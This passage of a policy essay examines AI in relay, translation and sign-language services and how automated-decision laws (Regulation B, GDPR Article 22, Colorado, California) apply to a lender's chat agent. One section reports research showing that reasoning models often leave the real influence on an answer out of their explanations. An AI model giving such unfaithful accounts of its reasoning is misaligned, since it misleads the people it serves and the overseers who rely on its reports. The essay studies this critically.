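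In the notice, the FCC also asked for views on accuracy standards for text relay. It suggested that these might need to be stricter than the standards for captions, because most caption users can hear some of the call, while most text relay users have only the text. It asked whether independent testers should measure accuracy and whether providers with poor results should be paid less.

In the notice, the FCC also suggested requiring software-generated captions of the interpreter's speech in video relay calls, since deaf callers cannot hear what the interpreter says for them. Someone who signed "I stopped the tablets in May" would see if the interpreter had said "March". Hearing people get this check when they hear themselves talk. The captions would help only users who read English comfortably, and a captioning error could make a good interpreter look careless. The FCC asked whether reading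 English while following ASL, which has a different grammar, might confuse people. Even so, captions are an inexpensive protection that an all-human service never had.

Comments closed on 16 April and reply comments on 18 May, according to the Southeast ADA Center (2026). In August the FCC issued an order with the same title as the notice, but the order only removed an outdated requirement about text format and did not settle the questions about AI.

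### Translation with no original

The health rule's review requirement works well for a leaflet. Software turns the English into Spanish, a translator corrects it once, and every Spanish-speaking patient gets the corrected text.

A hospital's generative agent that answers patients in Spanish writes a new reply each time, so having a translator review every reply is as impractical as having a broker's principal approve every message. The health rule's review requirement covers machine translation, so it arguably doesn't apply if the agent composes its reply directly in Spanish, with no English original. It does apply if the agent drafts the same advice in English and then translates it. The hospital must provide accurate language assistance in either case, but whether a translator ever reads the reply may depend on a technical choice that the patient can't see.

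The rules on spoken interpreting are unclear for a different reason. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes the health department's description of machine translation as "text based", which seems to leave out a tool that listens to a doctor and speaks to the patient in Vietnamese. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the framework does not clearly include or exclude AI. When a patient needs interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, who has to show proficiency in both languages and follow the profession's ethics. An AI tool could pass a language test, and although it can't belong to a profession, the company that runs it could accept the same duties by contract.

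Under the safest reading for patients, a hospital may provide the tool only if it also offers a human interpreter. Patients who prefer the tool could still use it, because the rule lets them decline language help.

### Sign language tools

AI has made less progress with sign language than with captions, at least in public products. *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (Glenn, 2026) reports that Google released a free tool in August that turns ASL into text on its Android phones, for uses such as web searches and messages. Even with perfect accuracy, the tool would not be a qualified interpreter, because it can write down what a deaf patient signs but does not sign the doctor's answer.

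The limit to low-stakes use fits the Justice Department's approach, under which the right aid depends on how long, complex and important the conversation is. A deaf shopper who could exchange written notes with a shop assistant could reasonably use the tool instead. But the stakes can rise during a conversation. A patient may use the tool to tell a receptionist that they have come for a repeat prescription, then mention chest pain. Somebody has to notice that the conversation now needs an interpreter, but the receptionist may carry on because the tool seems to be working.

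In 2018, years before this release, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters made a similar distinction in a statement on signing avatars, which are animated figures that sign. They accepted avatars for fixed information, such as railway station announcements, but opposed them for live or complex information and for anything important to deaf people's lives. This is close to the difference between scripted systems and generative agents. A fluent signer can check a station announcement before anyone relies on it, but not an answer that the avatar composes on the spot.

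### An imperfect tool or no help at all

Comparing software with a good interpreter assumes that an interpreter would otherwise be there. In News 12's *Deaf community advocates raise concerns about virtual interpreters in healthcare* (2026), Robert Russell, a deaf man in New York State, said that a doctor's office had ignored a request for an interpreter. Operators who caption phone calls are also in short supply at busy times. CaptionCall, which used human operators, got permission in 2021 to use speech recognition when none was free, according to the FCC's *CaptionCall Certified to Provide IP CTS Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021). Captions with some errors are more useful to a caller in that situation than no captions.

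The problem with this argument is that the tool can become a reason not to bring in an interpreter. Hospitals in the area told News 12 that they use human interpreters by video in emergencies or until an interpreter can reach the hospital. Deaf patients said staff give them video when they want an interpreter in the room. Sean Gerlis, a deaf advocate, recalled an emergency room where everyone talked at once and the interpreter on the screen could not tell who was speaking. Software would be cheaper than video and always available, so hospitals would be more tempted to use it instead of bringing in an interpreter.

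In an emergency, the health rule already lets a hospital with no qualified interpreter immediately available rely temporarily on an unqualified adult, such as a bilingual neighbour, while it finds a qualified one. The qualified interpreter must then confirm or supplement what that adult passed on. The clause does not mention software, but regulators could apply the same terms to it and extend them to deaf patients. A hospital could then use an AI tool in the first minutes, keep looking for an interpreter, and have the interpreter go back over what the patient had already said and agreed to.

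## Laws on automated decisions when a conversation decides by degrees

Laws on automated decisions give people rights when an organisation makes a decision about them, such as whether they get a loan, a job or a home. These include the right to know the reasons or to have a human review the decision. But a generative agent can settle the outcome before anyone makes a decision, by leading the person to give up.

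### A loan that nobody refused

Suppose someone asks an online lender's agent about borrowing $15,000 for a car. The agent asks about income and debts, and the person says they earn $4,000 a month and pay $1,900 of it (47.5%) towards existing debts. The agent replies that successful borrowers usually pay less than 43% of their income towards debts, that the person is unlikely to qualify at the moment, and that paying off a credit card first might help. The person ends the conversation and never applies.

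The person also has $12,000 in savings, which the agent never asked about. The lender's underwriters, the employees who decide applications, give weight to savings and would probably have approved the loan.

A human loan officer could make the same mistake, but an agent can make it thousands of times a month without it showing in the lender's figures. Suppose 10,000 people chat with the agent each month, 5,000 from each of two ethnic groups. It discourages 500 people in group A and 1,500 in group B from applying, and everyone else applies. The lender approves 75% of the applications from each group, so group A gets 3,375 loans and group B gets 2,625. An investigator who examines the applications will see the same approval rate for both groups and no sign of the 750 missing loans.

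### When a chat becomes an application

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and give the specific reasons, or explain how to obtain them. Regulation B defines an application as a request for credit that follows the lender's own procedures. If the lender takes applications on an online form, a chat does not seem to count as an application.

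Under the more generous official commentary on Regulation B, an inquiry can become an application because of how the lender responds, whatever the consumer asked for. If the lender evaluates information about a consumer, decides to decline and tells the consumer so, it has refused an application and owes a notice. For example, a lender has refused an application if it tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. A loan officer who hears a consumer's income but explains only the lender's general policies, without saying whether the consumer qualifies, has only answered an inquiry.

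The car-loan chat falls between these examples. The agent evaluated the person's income and debts and told them the result, but it said "unlikely" and left them free to apply. The lender can argue that it made a forecast and did not refuse the loan. The borrower can argue that a lender which sets up an agent to screen people out has decided to decline them, whatever wording the agent uses. The borrower's argument is stronger, but the outcome is uncertain, and a lender can improve its position by instructing the agent always to say "unlikely" and never "no".

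The notice would have helped here, because a typical one would have given "excessive obligations in relation to income" as the reason, and the borrower could have replied that they had savings.

### The ban on discouraging applicants

Regulation B also restricts what lenders say to people who have not applied. Until July 2026 it banned any statement that would discourage "on a prohibited basis" a reasonable person from applying. Those bases include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. They do not include debt, so even the old ban did not protect the car-loan borrower from bad advice about a debt ratio.

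The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has since narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) forbids a statement only if the lender knows or should know that it would cause a reasonable person to expect refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The ban covers only words and images, whereas the old commentary referred to "acts or practices". Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging everyone else.

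The CFPB also declared that the Act does not cover disparate impact, the theory that a policy can be unlawful because it hurts one group more than another without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended it. Before the change, someone in group B could have argued that the agent's pattern of advice was a discouraging practice with a discriminatory effect. Each chat contains only a remark about debt, which implies nothing about ethnicity. Unless the lender chose the debt ratio to disadvantage group B, the Act as the CFPB now reads it probably gives group B no protection. One commenter also warned the CFPB about the gap in the figures, pointing out that mortgage lenders need not report a denial for somebody who never applied.

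The ban still covers some conversations. The CFPB kept two examples of unlawful discouragement: telling a retired person not to bother applying, and using "interview scripts" that discourage applications on a prohibited basis. An examiner can check a script for such language, but an agent's instructions might not mention age at all, even if the agent gives retired people less favorable estimates than it gives workers with the same income.

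Some industry commenters wanted the CFPB to delete the words "should know", so that a lender would be liable only for statements it knew to be discouraging. That change would have shielded lenders from liability for almost anything their agents improvised, because no employee would have seen the statements. Under the wording the CFPB kept, a lender that never tested its agent on retired customers can still be liable. Ayres and Balkin recommend this kind of objective standard.

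The changes took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center, a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington, D.C. seeks to overturn them. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Act allows a ban on discouraging prospective applicants, but the ruling does not require the CFPB to keep the ban as broad as it was. The notice requirement and the definition of an application did not change.

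### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

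In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption that the word "solely" seems to create for any process in which a human gives the final answer. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only an outline of its method, saying the rest was a trade secret. It argued that the lender made the decision and that SCHUFA only supplied information.

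The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have to.

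That concern also applies to the car-loan chat, though the facts differ. In the SCHUFA case a lender relied on the score to refuse a contract, but in the chat only the borrower relied on the estimate, and the borrower could still have applied. A court could reasonably call the estimate advice rather than a decision. The borrower's case would be stronger if the agent hid the application form from people it had judged unlikely to qualify, because then they could not apply.

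### Rankings and summaries

Lenders also use agents to prepare files for employees. Suppose an agent ranks 100 applications and an underwriter reads only the top 40. The other 60 applicants lose their chance without a human looking at their files, so the text of Article 22 covers them almost directly. If the underwriter reads all 100 but nearly always follows the ranking, the SCHUFA reasoning should apply, since the ranking influences the decision in the same way a score does.

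A summary is a harder case. Suppose the agent writes a paragraph about each applicant and the underwriter decides from it. The agent recommends nothing, and a human makes every decision. But if the paragraph mentions a late payment and omits $12,000 in savings, it can lead to a refusal just as a low score can. The Court's test concerns how strongly the decision-maker relies on the automated output, and an underwriter who reads nothing else relies on it completely. The judgment could therefore cover summaries, but no EU court appears to have applied it that way.

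Reliance on a summary is also difficult to prove. The German court could compare scores with refusals, but a summary that makes no recommendation contains nothing to compare with the decision. A regulator could have a second underwriter decide the same 100 applications from the full files. If 15 decisions differ, and two underwriters reading full files normally disagree on five, the summaries probably changed about ten.

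### Reasons that did not move the model

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in a case about the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

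In the US, the commentary on Regulation B similarly requires the reasons in a refusal notice to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A traditional credit score makes this easy because it awards points for each factor, so the lender can list the factors on which the applicant lost the most points.

A language model provides no such list. If a lender asks a model why it assessed somebody as a poor risk, the model composes that answer like any other reply. People usually cite high debt as the reason for such an assessment, so the model is likely to cite it too, whether or not debt made the difference. The calculations behind the assessment are spread over an enormous number of internal values, and the model has no written record of them.

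In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced its choice. In those cases, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and R1's did so 39% of the time. Otherwise, the models gave other grounds for the answer, and these misleading accounts tended to be longer than the accurate ones.

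Both models are nearly two years old, and exam questions are not loan files, so a lender's agent today may have different rates. But the experiment shows that a detailed, sensible explanation is poor evidence of what influenced a model's answer. If an agent marked down 200 applicants because of their postcodes and mentioned this only 25% of the time, 150 of them would receive a notice with the wrong reason. They would waste effort correcting something that had not mattered, without learning about the postcodes.

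The Court's idea of comparing results from different data gives lenders a better method, provided they run each version many times, because a model's replies vary. Suppose the car-loan agent's answer is "unlikely to qualify" in 170 of 200 runs of the original chat, in 168 when only the postcode changes and in 40 when the person mentions savings. The savings evidently affected the answer and the postcode did not, whatever explanation the agent generates. A lender could also limit the agent to collecting facts and let a fixed formula assess them, so that the reasons come from the formula, but the formula would miss any savings the agent did not ask about.

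### Where the laws stand in December 2026

The laws differ most in how much a human must do for a system to fall outside the rules on automated decisions. The last column of the table applies each law to the car-loan borrower as if the chat had taken place where and when that law was in force.

| Law | Human involvement that matters | The car-loan borrower |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22, in force | A human decides without relying strongly on an automated score | Covered only if the estimate counts as a decision |
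| UK: Articles 22A to 22D, in force | "Meaningful human involvement" in the decision | Same doubt as in the EU |
| US: Regulation B notices, in force | Irrelevant, because the lender owes a notice whoever decides | Owed a notice only if the reply counts as a refusal |
| Colorado: SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Does not remove the duty to notify if the system's output affected the outcome | Perhaps told that the lender uses AI, but owed no notice afterwards |
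| California: privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | A reviewer who understands and analyses the output and can change the decision | Probably outside the rules |

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new articles came into force in February 2026. An organisation no longer needs one of the three narrow exemptions to make a fully automated decision, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data such as health records. It must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, a factor that also mattered in the SCHUFA judgment.

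The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a draft from the member states' governments that dropped the rewrite in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a later draft, which also keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions. The later draft's preamble would clarify that a lender can call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier to automate refusals but would not change what counts as a decision.

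EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. Final talks cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so Article 22 still applies as it stood at the time of the SCHUFA judgment.

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, but the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the old Act was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

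Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Consequential decisions include those about loans, jobs, housing, insurance and health care. A company must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the outcome is adverse, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. A lender need not send a separate notice if its federal refusal notice contains what Colorado requires.

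The Colorado bill's definition of a consequential decision includes an "action" that relates to someone's access to a loan, which might cover the agent's estimate. But the bill defines an adverse outcome as a decision that denies or restricts access, and the borrower could still apply. The bill also exempts systems that answer consumers' questions in ordinary language, if nobody intends or configures them for consequential decisions and a policy prohibits using their output in one. The lender could adopt such a policy and follow it, because its underwriters never see the chats. Only the borrower uses the agent's output, and the policy does not bind borrowers.

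California's privacy agency narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology as it drafted its regulations. According to the National Law Review, the agency's 2023 draft covered any system that helped a human decide "in whole or in part", and the next draft required the output to be a "key factor". Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Newsom urged caution to avoid stifling the industry. The final regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the test for human involvement that Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

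Where the regulations apply, people can opt out of some automated decisions and ask how a system reached one. Wilson Elser says they generally cover companies with more than $25 million in annual revenue or with data on at least 100,000 Californians. The regulations list lending among the significant decisions, but the privacy law behind them exempts information that federal financial privacy law already covers. That includes what people tell a lender to find out whether they might qualify for a loan, so the car-loan chat is probably exempt whether or not the agent made a decision.

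### Influence or final decision

Under California's choice, a company can tell whether its process qualifies. It can name the reviewer, describe the training and show the reviewer's power to overrule the system. But a company can meet the test on paper. A reviewer who clears 300 files in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, enough to read an agent's summary and press a button. The regulations require analysis, but an investigator would have to show that the reviewer did none, usually from the company's own records.

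Colorado's trigger is harder to avoid, since adding a human does not remove the duty to notify, but it is also much harder to define. Almost every decision now depends partly on software, so the legislators had to exempt 14 kinds of technology by name, from calculators to spell-checkers. They also exempted systems that only summarise information for human review without producing an inference that materially influences the outcome. But a summary that leaves out the savings may greatly influence the outcome, and the company may never find out. A duty that depends on influence therefore works best when the output is a score or a ranking, because somebody can count how often the human agreed with it.

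On balance, Colorado's trigger is better for agents that work behind an employee. A person denied a loan cares whether the system changed the result, and a reviewer who appears careful can hide that it did. The broader trigger adds a modest burden because Colorado mainly requires notices, correction and review on request. A law that banned or strictly limited such systems would have more reason to use a narrow trigger.

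Neither trigger helps the car-loan borrower much, because both require a decision by the lender that the system made or influenced. The commentary on Regulation B comes closest to a solution. Its test is whether the lender assessed someone's own information and gave them a negative answer, much as the test for an investment recommendation is how a customer would reasonably take a message. The CFPB could add an example in which an agent is told a person's income and debts and replies that they are unlikely to qualify, and state that this is a refusal. A legislature could apply the same idea to jobs and housing.

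Lenders could fairly object that if every discouraging estimate required a notice, some of them would instruct their agents to avoid estimates and tell everyone to apply. People with no real chance would then spend time on applications and might get a credit inquiry on their record. The risk seems worth taking, because the notice could be short and the agent could deliver it during the chat. The agent would say that the estimate used only the 47.5% debt ratio, that the lender also considers savings, and that the person can still apply or ask for a human. A lender that could not give that notice accurately would have a good reason not to let its agent give estimates.
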